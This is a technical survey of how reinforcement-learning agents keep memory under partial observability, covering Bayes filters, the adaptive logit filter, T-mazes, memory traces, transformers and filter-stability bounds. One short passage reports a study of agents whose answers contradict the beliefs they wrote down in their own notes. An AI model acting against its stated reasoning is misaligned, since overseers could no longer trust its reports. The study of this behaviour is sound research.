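If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the state is equally likely to switch or stay the same. The prediction step then gives even odds whatever the agent believed before, and the next reading brings the belief back to 0.90, so earlier readings add nothing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that memory of any kind may offer little in highly random environments. That holds when randomness makes the next state independent of the current one, as it does here. The disturbances in the heated tank were also random, but each changed the temperature only slightly, so earlier readings were still useful.

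### The belief update in logarithms

In a linear recurrent memory, the new memory vector is a matrix times the old one, plus some function of the latest input:

$$z_t = A\, z_{t-1} + \phi(o_t)$$

The function $\phi$ can be a neural network, and in some versions the matrix $A$ depends on the last action. The old memory enters only through multiplication by $A$, so a computer can process all the steps of a long sequence in parallel during training, which is much faster than going through them one by one. But the Bayes filter multiplies and rescales probabilities, which a linear rule can't do in general.

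Taking logarithms helps, because it turns products into sums. Let $w_t(s)$ be the logarithm of the belief in state $s$, without the rescaling. The Bayes filter then becomes

$$w_{t+1}(s') = \log \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, e^{w_t(s)} + \log O(o_{t+1} \mid s')$$

To recover the belief, the agent exponentiates the entries and divides each result by the sum of the results (a softmax). The second term depends only on the new reading, so a linear memory can include it in $\phi$. A linear memory cannot compute the first term exactly because that term contains the logarithm of a sum.

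The problem disappears if every action permutes the states, which means that each state leads to exactly one next state and no two states lead to the same one. The sum then has a single non-zero term, and the logarithm cancels the exponential:

$$w_{t+1}(s') = w_t(s) + \log O(o_{t+1} \mid s')$$

Here $s$ is the one state that leads to $s'$. On a ring where moves never fail, a step clockwise shifts all 12 entries by one place, and the agent then adds the evidence from the new reading. A linear memory of 12 numbers can do this exactly if the last action selects the shift, and it keeps everything that matters from the full history.

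Reliable moves alone don't guarantee a linear update. In the four-square corridor from the first section, a move east takes the agent to square 4 from both square 3 and square 4, because of the wall. The new entry for square 4 then contains $\log(e^{w_t(3)} + e^{w_t(4)})$, which isn't linear. Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear memory can still handle such merging exactly if the transitions are deterministic and don't depend on actions, because after a few steps the only states still possible are ones that permute among themselves. They found no easy way to extend this result to an agent that chooses between actions that merge different states.

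Randomness also makes the update nonlinear. In the two-state chain, the log odds (the difference between the two entries of $w$) summarise the belief, and each reading adds or subtracts $\log 9 \approx 2.20$. If the chain always switches, the prediction step only reverses the sign of the log odds. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it also shrinks their magnitude, from 2.20 to 1.82 and from 4.39 to 2.73, so doubling the input doesn't double the output. The magnitude after prediction cannot exceed $\log 19 \approx 2.94$, because the chain always has a 5% chance of not switching.

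### The adaptive logit filter

A linear update has no such limit. Suppose an agent assumes the chain always switches. Ten consistent readings bring its log odds to 22. If the chain then fails to switch once, the agent needs ten correct readings to return to even odds. The exact filter needs only two to favour the right state again, even after a long run of consistent readings.

The adaptive logit filter of Zhao and colleagues solves this by gradually discounting old evidence:

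$$w_{t+1} = (1 - \delta)\, P(a_t)\, w_t + \delta \log O(o_{t+1} \mid \cdot)$$

The matrix $P(a_t)$ shifts the entries as the action would move the agent if it worked perfectly, and $\delta$ is the forgetting rate. With $\delta = 0.2$, the filter gives the readings the same weights as the kernel of the tank's slow thermometer. Unlike the thermometer, the filter shifts old evidence along with the agent before adding new evidence, so the averaging removes mainly noise.

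The forgetting rate has to balance two kinds of error. If it is too high, the filter relies on too few readings and follows their noise. If it is too low, the filter takes too long to recover from an irregular transition, such as a failure to switch. Zhao and colleagues prove that the filter's error rate, the probability that its most likely state is wrong, goes to zero with $\varepsilon$ if

$$\delta \to 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta} \to 0$$

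The filter's memory spans about $1/\delta$ steps, and irregular transitions are about $1/\varepsilon$ steps apart. The conditions therefore require the memory to keep growing as the environment becomes more regular, but to stay much shorter than the time between irregular transitions. The proof also assumes that every reading is possible in every state and, when the agent chooses actions, that no two states give the same distribution of readings.

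A good choice is $\delta = \lambda / \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\lambda$ must be below a limit that depends on the sensor and the permutation. For the two-state chain the limit is about 0.72. With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.005$, the memory spans about eight steps, while irregular transitions are 200 steps apart. The error rate is then at most of order

$$\varepsilon \log \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

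An irregular transition happens on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of steps, and the filter then needs a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ to recover, so its error rate is of order $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$. This expression equals 0.046 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 0.0069 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The exact Bayes filter has an error rate of the same order, although its constant factor may be smaller.

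Simulations of the chain agreed with the theorem. With this choice of $\delta$, the error fell towards zero as $\varepsilon$ shrank and stayed close to the exact filter's. The error didn't approach zero with $\delta = \varepsilon^2$, which makes the filter forget old readings too slowly, or with $\delta = 1$, which makes it use only the latest reading.

The theorem covers the filter's best guess but not its confidence. In the two-state chain, the filter's log odds are a weighted average of terms of size 2.20, so if the filter starts from even odds, its softmax output never exceeds 0.90. But with $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the exact belief reaches 0.993 after a long run of consistent readings. A policy that must decide whether to gather more evidence would need to learn to correct the filter's confidence.

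### What the agents learned in RingWorld

The agent in RingWorld can move one or two steps in either direction. Each move has a 5% chance of going one step too far and a 5% chance of falling one step short. At every step the agent receives the number of one beacon, and nearby beacons are more likely than distant ones. Each number is weak evidence of the agent's position. If the beacons were evenly spaced, an agent right beside one would receive its number only 53% of the time.

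The agent gains reward for each step at position 2 or 3 and loses reward at positions 6, 11 and 12. It can't stand still, so its best option is to alternate between 2 and 3. It then has to keep track of which one it is on, much as in the two-state chain.

Zhao and colleagues trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much the policy changes in each update. They compared several memories with eight random seeds each. Two were S5, a standard linear recurrent layer. Another was Deep ALF, which has the structure of the adaptive logit filter but learns its constants from a random start:

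| Memory | Size | Memory learned? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact belief | 12 | No | Highest return |
| Exact log-beliefs, without softmax | 12 | No | Slow training, large differences between seeds |
| Adaptive logit filter | 12 | No | Fast training, high return |
| Deep ALF | 12 | Yes | Below the fixed filter |
| S5 | 12 | Yes | Clearly below Deep ALF |
| S5 | 256 | Yes | About the same as Deep ALF |

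The first two rows show that having the right information isn't enough to train a good policy. The policy trained badly on the log-beliefs, even though they determine the belief exactly. Every reading adds the logarithm of a probability, which is negative, so all 12 entries keep falling. The policy network then has to find small differences between increasingly large negative numbers. Softmax removes the common drift, and the adaptive logit filter prevents it by forgetting old readings.

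In a sample episode, the filter's approximation led to a wrong estimate of the agent's position after two unlikely beacon signals at position 3, while the exact belief did not have this error.

The comparison with S5 is harder to interpret. Deep ALF has a separate shift for each action, while S5 applies the same matrix at every step. The reported sizes of S5's input network also suggest that it received the four beacon signals but not the agent's actions. If so, a small S5 memory did badly at least partly because it lacked the actions, which are half of the history, rather than because training failed to find a good solution. Deep ALF also benefited from a structure designed for a ring, and its input stage used 48 parameters, compared with 33,280 for the larger S5.

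When Deep ALF started from the true constants and continued to learn, it slightly outperformed the fixed filter and came close to the exact belief. Starting with a random sensor model or forgetting rate did little harm, and starting with random shifts did slightly more. Deep ALF was therefore capable of a good solution from the beginning, but training from a fully random start didn't quite find it.

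### Do trained networks contain beliefs?

An ordinary recurrent network does not receive the belief, but it might learn something like it through training. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested this on five types of recurrent network trained with Q-learning. They estimated the mutual information (how many bits one variable reveals about another) between each network's memory and the exact belief.

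One task was a T-maze, where the first observation shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. With a corridor of length 50, there are 102 combinations of position and correct turn. The agent's moves are reliable, so the exact belief always identifies the right combination, and a perfect memory would contain $\log_2 102 \approx 6.67$ bits about it. The best networks' memories contained about 6.5 bits. No network with less than 5 bits in memory achieved the highest possible return, and the correlation between information and return was 0.82. In a longer maze, a maze with random moves, and two tasks with a noisy altitude sensor, the correlations were between 0.53 and 0.60.

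These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because they combine networks from different stages of training, and anything that grows during training would correlate with the return. In a more convincing experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, along with noisy observations of them. During training, the memory's information about the relevant variables rose while its information about the irrelevant ones fell. Training therefore seems to select the part of the belief that matters for the task.

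The T-maze networks also stored more than they needed for acting. To choose well, an agent only has to remember the correct turn and recognise the junction. Q-learning also has to predict the discounted return, which depends on the remaining distance. This probably explains why the networks tracked the agent's position so precisely. A method that learns only a policy might keep less of the belief in memory.

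High mutual information shows that the belief can be read out of the memory, but not that the memory works like a belief. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*. They trained one network to translate memories into beliefs and another to translate beliefs into memories. The memories and beliefs match only if both translations are accurate and the agent earns the same return when it acts on the translated version.

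Recurrent agents trained only on reward often failed this test even when their policies were optimal. One reason is that an agent's memory can differ between histories that lead to the same belief. For example, if a slot machine has fixed odds, a win followed by a loss supports the same belief as a loss followed by a win, but a network may store the two sequences differently. This does no harm in familiar situations, but the agent has to learn the right response to each sequence separately.

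Kuo and colleagues also trained agents whose memory learned to predict the next observation and reward, while a separate policy network learned from the reward. Their memories came closer to the exact belief than those of ordinary recurrent agents trained on reward alone. In one task, one of ten slot machines paid 5 and the rest paid 1. An eleventh paid at most 1, but its payout showed which machine paid 5. Only the agents with prediction training learned to use the eleventh machine to find the best one. The ordinary recurrent agents could in principle have represented the same policy, but they didn't learn it. Lambrechts, in *Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, likewise reports that world models learn faster and summarise the history better if they also predict extra information available during training.

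An agent with a correct belief may still fail to act on it. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studies agents that write down which answers they still consider possible, and this note is the only reasoning they carry to the next step. The simulator calculates the exact belief, so it can check the note and the action separately. Agents sometimes gave answers that contradicted their own notes. The proposed remedy is to reward both accurate notes and actions that make good use of the evidence.

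### Memories that record uncertainty

Some designers build a record of uncertainty into a network's memory. Luis and colleagues trained a network with Kalman filters on noisy control tasks, and it stores a mean and a variance for each number in its memory.

In another task, the agent has to decide whether the average of a noisy signal is above or below zero. It can request more readings before it answers, sometimes with a penalty. The Kalman network performed as well as an agent that received the exact Bayesian mean and standard deviation. It requested more readings than the other networks, especially when the signal was noisy or its average was close to zero. With more noise than in training, it did worse than the agent with the exact values but better than the other networks.

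The policy in this network receives only the means. When Luis and colleagues also gave it the variances, the results got worse. But they tested this on control tasks, where the variance serves mainly to weight the readings, so their result is weak evidence about tasks where the agent has to decide when it is certain enough to stop.

Xiao (2026), in *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, did give the policy both an estimate and its uncertainty. The design builds on RWKV, a recurrent architecture for language models, but the experiment used a simplified version. The agent had to guess a hidden label, +1 or −1, from readings whose noise level varied between episodes. The average returns with three seeds were:

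| Memory | Noise as in training | Stronger noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.909 ± 0.006 | 0.630 ± 0.008 |
| Ordinary recurrent summary | 0.924 ± 0.008 | 0.643 ± 0.011 |
| Estimate and uncertainty | 0.919 ± 0.013 | 0.650 ± 0.015 |

The differences between the two recurrent memories are within the margin of error. The task is a poor test of memory, since an agent without memory did almost as well. Such an agent can wait for an extreme reading and then guess. Training the memory to match the exact belief didn't help, and under stronger noise it reduced the return to 0.634.

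### Sensors that drop out

A sensor can also fail to deliver a reading. Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues (2026), in *When Sensors Fail*, trained PPO agents on four MuJoCo tasks while groups of sensors switched off at random. A failed sensor read zero, and the agent received a list of which sensors were working. They compared a memoryless network, three recurrent or state-space networks and three transformer-based networks, with eight seeds each.

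When all sensors worked, the memoryless network often did best, as expected when the observation is already close to a Markov state. When sensors failed, a standard transformer had the highest median return on all four tasks. The recurrent and state-space networks often did little better than the memoryless one, and sometimes did worse. Two transformers with more elaborate designs also did badly, so attention to past observations isn't enough by itself.

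The settings used by Vogt-Lowell and colleagues imply very short sensor failures, although they describe the failures as persistent. A working sensor group has a 55% chance of failing at the next step, and a failed group has a 90% chance of recovering. Each sensor therefore works about 61% of the time, and an average outage lasts 1.1 steps. A missing value was usually available one or two steps earlier. The experiment shows how well agents fill brief gaps, but gives little evidence about how they handle a sensor that stays broken for seconds.

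This may also explain why the transformer did well here but poorly in some of Luis and colleagues' noisy tasks. When a sensor drops out, its last working reading is exact, and the transformer can look it up in its window of recent observations. With noise, every reading is slightly wrong, and the agent has to weigh many of them against each other. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

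A gated recurrent network, one of the types that Vogt-Lowell and colleagues tested, could in principle handle short gaps well by keeping each sensor's last value and overwriting it whenever the list marks a new one as valid. Its weak results therefore point to a failure of training, at least within the million steps given to each agent. None of the agents received their past actions, which would have helped them work out how the robot had moved since the last valid reading. A comparison with a memoryless network given a plain list of the last few observations and actions would show whether the task needs a transformer.

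## A corridor with a clue at its entrance

Each reading in RingWorld adds a little evidence about the agent's position, but in a T-maze the agent gets all the evidence it needs from a single reading, long before it can use it. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where it sees a clue, such as a red or green tile. It then passes identical grey tiles until it reaches a junction that looks the same whichever clue it saw. The reward is up if the clue was red and down if it was green. The task comes from neuroscience, and Bram Bakker brought it to reinforcement learning in 2001.

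The version in *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) gives 4 points for the correct turn and takes away 1 for the wrong one. An agent that remembers the clue earns 4 every time, while a memoryless agent has to guess and earns 1.5 on average.

The agent sees the clue without delay or noise, and no kernel mixes it with other observations. The agent therefore only has to remember the clue, with nothing to deconvolve or average. It can't infer the clue from its past actions, because it walks the same way after either one.

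### A long window or a single bit

A window has to reach from the junction back to the clue. With 14 grey tiles in between, it needs 16 entries. With only 15 entries, it no longer includes the clue when the agent reaches the junction, so the agent has to guess. *Decision Titan* (2026) tested a transformer with a context of five steps in a T-maze that required six. The transformer failed, but a version with an added long-term memory solved the maze.

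One stored bit would also be enough. The agent sets the bit when it sees the clue, keeps it unchanged on grey tiles and reads it at the junction. This works for a corridor of any length.

*Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability* (2026) measured how much memory networks use when trained to copy an expert. With two possible clues, the successful networks carried between 1.0 and 1.5 bits along the corridor and nothing after the junction. With four clues, they carried exactly 2 bits. The Q-learning networks in Lambrechts and colleagues' T-maze stored more because they also tracked the agent's position.

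Some proofs show that a short window of recent observations is enough if those observations reveal the hidden state, but grey tiles reveal nothing about the clue.

### Learning which observations to keep

*Beyond Sliding Windows* (Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues, 2025) proposes adaptive stacking, which gives the agent a fixed number of memory slots. At each step, the agent picks a move and a slot to empty, and the next observation goes into that slot. The ordinary reward trains both choices. A T-maze requires only two slots, one for the clue and one for the latest observation. On each grey tile, the agent should delete its observation of the previous grey tile and keep the clue.

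The agents trained with PPO for a million steps in a maze of length 16 and were then tested in one of length one million. With two slots, they always turned the correct way, whether the policy was a feedforward network, a long short-term memory (LSTM) recurrent network or a transformer. All three failed with a plain window of 16 entries.

The window was bound to fail, since a window of 16 can't contain a clue from a million steps ago. The success with two slots is more interesting, though it took less generalization than the length of the maze suggests. The memory contains "green, grey" on both the tenth tile and the millionth, so the agent had already seen every input in training. This maze also moves the agent forward whatever it does, so the agent only had to keep choosing the right slot. It had to do this very reliably, because an agent that deleted the clue by mistake once in 100,000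 steps on average would still have it at the end in only about one attempt in 22,000.

The method also worked on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target. The target moved every 50 steps and was visible for only two of them, and the arm's velocities were hidden. An agent with four slots did better than one with a full window, and could still remember the target after a million steps.

Learning what to keep gets harder as the corridor gets longer. With a fixed number of slots, agents in longer mazes spent more steps without the clue in memory. An untrained agent that empties one of its two slots at random keeps the clue past 14 grey tiles about once in 16,000 episodes, so it rarely gets the chance to learn what the clue is for. The transformer version matched a full window in small mazes but struggled in larger ones.

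Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that adaptive stacking finds an optimal policy if the agent has enough memory slots and learns from whole returns. For Q-learning, they also assume that all histories leading to the same memory have the same value. This assumption fails in their example of a robot that has to deliver coffee without stepping on any decorations. If the robot's memory no longer shows whether it has stepped on one, the same memory can be followed by a reward or by no reward.

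They list the T-maze among the tasks that meet this condition, but the T-maze fails it when rewards are discounted. In a corridor with three grey tiles, the memory "green, grey" can occur at three distances from the reward, where its value is $\gamma^3$, $\gamma^2$ or $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent learns the average, 0.980, although the true value on the first grey tile is 0.970. This error is harmless because the best action is the same at all three distances. Q-learning did work in their T-mazes, but their proof doesn't explain why.

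Adaptive stacking suits clues better than noisy sensors. It stores individual observations, and two stored readings can't replace an average of 50.

### Fading averages of past observations

Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade (2025), in *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces*, give the agent an average of everything it has seen, with less weight on older observations:

$$z_t = \lambda z_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda)\, o_t$$

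They call $z_t$ a memory trace. Each observation is a vector with a 1 in the position for that observation and zeros elsewhere, so in the T-maze the trace has four entries, for red, green, grey and the junction. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the trace follows the same rule as the tank's slow thermometer, but here the agent does the smoothing itself. Undoing the thermometer's smoothing amplified the noise that was added after it, but no noise enters the trace after the agent has computed it.

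Suppose a window would need $k$ entries to reach the clue. At the junction, the clue's weight in the trace is $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, which is largest when $\lambda = (k-1)/k$:

| Window needed ($k$) | Clue's weight with $\lambda = 0.5$ | Clue's weight with $\lambda = (k-1)/k$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.019 |
| 100 | $8 \times 10^{-31}$ | 0.0037 |

The clue's weight falls exponentially as the corridor gets longer if $\lambda$ is fixed, but only in proportion to $1/k$ if the best $\lambda$ is used for each corridor.

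Eberhard and colleagues prove that two different finite histories never produce the same trace if $\lambda$ is rational and the observations are linearly independent, as they are here. In principle, then, the trace loses no information. But histories that differ only in old observations produce nearly identical traces, so the agent's network must give very different outputs for almost the same input. Networks learn such steep functions less easily than smooth ones.

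The trace can also blur the order of events. With two observations, A and B, and $\lambda = 0.62$, the history A, B, B (newest first) gives A a weight of 0.380, while B, A, A gives it 0.382. An agent that needs to know which observation came last would have trouble telling from the trace alone, so it helps to supply the latest observation separately.

Eberhard and colleagues compare traces with windows by measuring how large a set of value functions the learner has to search, while limiting how steep the functions of the trace may be. For $\lambda$ below one half, the two are equivalent. Any window has a matching trace that predicts returns at least as well and enlarges the search by at most a constant factor. For larger $\lambda$, the trace can be far more efficient. In the T-maze with four observations, the measure grows like $4^k$ for windows and at most like $k^3$ for traces.

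AIhub's *Memory traces in reinforcement learning* (2025), a plain-language account by Eberhard, describes this as exponential growth in the data needed to learn with windows. The theorem is narrower because it concerns a learner that allows for every possible window, although only two sequences of observations occur if the agent walks straight to the junction. The data requirement is also only an upper bound, so a larger search doesn't prove that learning must take longer.

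Eberhard and colleagues trained PPO agents in T-mazes with 50 random seeds, giving some a window of observations as long as the corridor and others the current observation plus a trace. In long corridors, the agents with the trace succeeded more often. This may be partly because the agents controlled their own steps, and one wasted step pushes the clue out of a window that only just fits the corridor but barely weakens the trace. However, both memories relied on knowing the corridor's length, which the researchers used to set the window and $\lambda$.

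They also tested prediction in a random walk over 1,001 positions divided into 11 regions. Half the time the agent saw its current region, and otherwise it saw a random one. A trace needs 11 learned weights for this task. A table of all possible windows needs 1,331 weights for three observations and 161,051 for five, and it did significantly worse than the trace. Joining the recent observations into one vector needs far fewer weights than the table, but it didn't beat the trace.

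### Why recurrent networks are hard to train over long gaps

A recurrent network has to learn its own rule for updating its memory. Training it to store the clue requires calculating how a change in its memory at the entrance would have affected the result at the junction. Backpropagation through time does this by working backwards through the episode, multiplying the error signal at each step by a factor that measures how strongly the new memory depends on the old one.

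If that factor is 0.9, only 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps. This is the vanishing gradient problem. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold, which makes training unstable. An LSTM has gates that control what it stores, keeps and outputs, so it can learn to keep the factor close to 1. With a factor of 0.99, 37% of the signal survives 100 steps, but only 0.004% survives 1,000.

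Training on long sequences also takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually cut episodes into shorter pieces. The error signal stops at each cut, so if the clue is in an earlier piece, the network never learns that storing it would have helped. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) therefore uses pieces long enough for an exploring agent to cross the corridor on average, and makes the agent explore mainly to the right. This works when the length of the maze is known, but in most tasks nobody knows in advance how old the important observation will be.

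Nangue Tasse and colleagues also point out that every training update changes the network, so the memories it computed earlier no longer match those it would compute now. A recurrent agent has to recompute them from the stored observations, so it needs a long record while it is learning, even if it can act without one.

In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) avoid these problems by not training the memory. They give a recurrent network random weights, freeze them, and train only the layers around it. In one version, this left 331,778 of 1,119,746 parameters to train. The frozen networks could recall information over hundreds of steps. They matched trained networks on most tasks and did slightly worse on a few.

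One of their frozen memories, the linear recurrent unit (LRU), works much like a large set of memory traces that fade at different rates. The agent doesn't need to be given the corridor's length, because some of the rates are likely to suit that length. But frozen memories don't suit every task. Agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting in an earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite.

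### Remembering a clue and crediting an action

An agent can fail in a long maze even if its memory works, because it also has to work out which of its actions led to the reward. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) separates these two problems by defining a length for each. The memory length is the number of recent observations the agent needs. The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more in total than the alternatives.

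Two T-mazes differ in where the clue is. In the passive maze, the agent sees the clue at the start and loses a little reward whenever it falls behind schedule on the way to the junction. A bad step lowers the reward immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1, while the memory length is the whole episode. In the active maze, the clue is one step to the left of the start. The agent has to step back to see it, and doing so increases its reward only at the final turn, so both lengths equal the whole episode.

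Ni and colleagues compared an LSTM with a transformer, using ten random seeds and up to 10 million training steps. A transformer keeps past observations in its context and looks them up through attention, so the error signal can reach the clue directly, however long the corridor is. In the passive maze, the transformer solved every length they tried, up to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where it did worse than an agent that walks to the junction and guesses.

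In the active maze, both failed at 250 steps. The transformer had already remembered information for much longer than that, and it did reach the junction, so Ni and colleagues conclude that credit assignment was the obstacle. Stepping left to see the clue doesn't help the agent until it has learned to use the clue, which it can't do without stepping left. Adding layers to the transformer helped at lengths of up to about 100 steps but not beyond, and four layers were no better than two.

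Adaptive stacking turns remembering into a credit assignment problem, because the reward for keeping the clue comes only at the junction. It also makes that problem easier, because every grey tile produces the same memory, so a value learned one step before the junction applies to the whole corridor.

### How the architectures compare

In 2022, Ni and colleagues designed a recurrent agent for a wide range of POMDPs. Wang and Chen (2025), in *A Convolution and Attention Based Encoder for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, credit it with the best results of its time. The 2023 study replaced the agent's LSTM with a transformer and tested both versions on simulated robots with hidden positions or velocities. These tasks require only a few recent observations, and on most of them the LSTM learned from less data.

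*Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) tested an LSTM, a transformer and the LRU on three tasks with strings of symbols. In one, the agent has to compare the first symbol with the last. This is close to a T-maze and suits attention well, because the agent can look up the first symbol and ignore the ones in between. Another is parity, where every symbol can change the answer. In the hardest, the agent has to track repeated rearrangements of five objects, and the paper proves that its transformer can't do this for strings of every length. All three networks did well on short strings. As the strings got longer, the LSTM did best, followed by the LRU and then the transformer.

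The passive T-maze requires only one lookup, so the transformer's success there doesn't show that it remembers better in general. A recurrent network can struggle to hold a single clue for 1,000 steps yet do well when it must update its memory constantly.

*ALER* (2026) used an endless T-maze with several corridors in a row, where the agent has to replace the old clue with a new one. Each corridor had a random length of 2 to 5 steps. The success rates, averaged over five seeds, included:

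| Memory | 1 corridor | 3 corridors | 5 corridors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| S5 (state-space model) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GTrXL (transformer) | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.04 |

ALER's own memory, which learns when to rewrite its contents, also scored 1.00 throughout, so we can't tell from these mazes whether it is better than an LSTM or S5. If success means getting every turn right, guessing would score 0.50, 0.13 and 0.03. The transformer therefore seems to have learned nothing from the clues, even with a single short corridor. Attention can easily reach back five steps, so training is the likely cause. ALER's comparison used PPO, which discards data after a few updates, while Ni and colleagues used a form of Q-learning that can reuse old data many times.

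Designs that don't overwrite their memory still do better in very long corridors. *Memo* (2025) compared a transformer that keeps adding to its memory with a recurrent version in a T-maze of 2,000 steps. The recurrent version sometimes reached a perfect score, but never held it for three checkpoints in a row.

Wang and Chen use a smaller design that applies convolution and attention to a fixed window of past observations. On continuous control tasks, it did better than recurrent networks with the same number of parameters. In a T-maze, it would fail as soon as the corridor was too long for the window to include the clue at the entrance.

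## A combination lock without feedback

A combination lock gives the agent no clue until the episode ends, unlike a T-maze, which shows its clue once. Suppose a lock opens after one particular sequence of 10 actions, with 4 choices for each. The agent gets the same observation after every action, then a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't. There are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences.

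*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes such a lock as a POMDP with a good state and a bad state at each step. The agent starts in the good state and stays there as long as every action is correct. One wrong action puts it in the bad state for the rest of the episode.

A perfect record of the history doesn't help. Each failed attempt rules out just one sequence, so an agent that never repeats itself needs 524,288 attempts to have an even chance of opening the lock.

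Now suppose the lock clicks after every correct action. The agent's memory is no better than before, but the clicks give it useful information to remember, so it can find the code one action at a time. Each position takes at most three failed attempts, because after three failures only one choice is left. The agent opens the lock on the 31st attempt at the latest, and on the 16th on average.

### Information, samples and computation

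Learning to act on a history can fail for three different reasons, and variants of the lock separate them.

If the code changes at random before every episode, the agent lacks the information to open the lock more than about once in a million attempts, however much data and computing power it has. The heated tank had a milder form of this problem, because no reading reflected the last two disturbances.

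If the code is fixed but unknown to the agent, learning it takes too many samples. The agent's past actions determine whether it is in the good state, but it can't tell which state it is in without knowing the code. Liu and colleagues report that the number of episodes any algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of steps, $H$.

If the agent knows the code, the problem is easy. But in other POMDPs, finding the best policy takes too much computation even with a complete model. Suppose there are 1,000 locks with two choices at each step, and each lock opens if the agent takes at least one of three particular actions, such as "left at step 2, right at step 5 or right at step 9". The environment picks one lock without revealing which, and the agent has to enter a sequence without feedback. The agent knows what opens each lock, but only a sequence that opens all 1,000 is certain to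 work. Finding one is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in POMDPs with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the problem's size. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, add that even getting within a fixed distance of the best return is PSPACE-hard, and that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard. This is why exact solutions are feasible only for small problems.

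These are worst cases. Golowich and colleagues point out that the hard problems in the simpler of the 1987 proofs, like the lock, give the agent no observations about the hidden state. Much of the later theory is therefore about how informative the observations must be for a history to help.

### When old errors fade

A window discards everything that happened before it. This does little harm if the agent's earlier beliefs would no longer affect its current one. One test is to give two Bayes filters different starting beliefs but the same actions and observations. The filter is stable if the two beliefs converge. In a T-maze they don't, because a filter that starts out certain of a red clue and one that starts out certain of a green clue both receive the same grey tiles.

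Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q Learning for POMDPs*, use filter stability to limit the loss from a window that reaches back $N$ steps. They compare the true belief with one that starts $N$ steps ago from a fixed distribution and then uses the same actions and observations. Let $L_t$ be the expected difference between the two beliefs under the worst possible policy. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, the window policy loses at most

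$$\frac{2\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t L_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between −1 and 1, and the same $L$ at every step, this is $200L$. The best and worst possible returns are 20 apart, and $L$ must be at most 0.005 to guarantee a loss of at most 1.

Kara and Yüksel also prove that Q-learning on windows converges to a policy that meets this bound. The result requires that the agent keep trying every action after every possible window, and that the hidden state have a unique long-run distribution while the agent explores. That distribution serves as the fixed starting belief, and the agent never has to calculate it.

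*Finite-Time Convergence and Regret Guarantees for Neural Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs* (2026) describes two main ways to guarantee that errors fade exponentially. One relies on Dobrushin coefficients, which measure how much the possible next states, or the possible observations, overlap between different states. The other relies on informative observations.

Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Model-Based Learning of Near-Optimal Finite-Window Policies in POMDPs*, rely on overlap. They assume that every action can lead from any of the $S$ states to any other with probability at least $p$, and that every observation has probability at least $q$ in every state. A window of $m$ observations then costs at most

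$$\frac{4\,(1 - Spq)^{m-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

on top of the error from limited data. The two-state chain from the RingWorld section switches 95% of the time and has a 90% accurate sensor, so $p = 0.05$, $q = 0.1$ and $Spq = 0.01$. For a loss of at most 1, the formula requires a window of 598 observations. The data requirement also grows exponentially with the window. With two actions, each extra step multiplies it by at least 400.

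This is far too pessimistic for the chain, because a more accurate sensor lowers $q$ and so makes the bound worse. Jordan and Kamgarpour need noisy observations for a different reason, to ensure that every possible window appears often enough in the data.

Golowich and colleagues take the other route and assume nothing about how the state moves. They call a sensor observable if different beliefs always predict clearly different observations. Formally, there must be a constant $\eta > 0$ such that for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$,

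$$\lVert \mathbb{O} b - \mathbb{O} b' \rVert_1 \ge \eta\, \lVert b - b' \rVert_1$$

Here $\mathbb{O}b$ is the distribution of observations that belief $b$ predicts, and the double bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. The chain's sensor has $\eta = 0.8$, and the lock has $\eta = 0$. If one filter starts with the right belief and another starts with equal odds for all states, the expected difference between them after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\eta^4)^t S$.

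For the chain, this falls below 0.005 after 12 steps. Kara and Yüksel's formula therefore gives the same guarantee with a window of 13 observations instead of the earlier 598.

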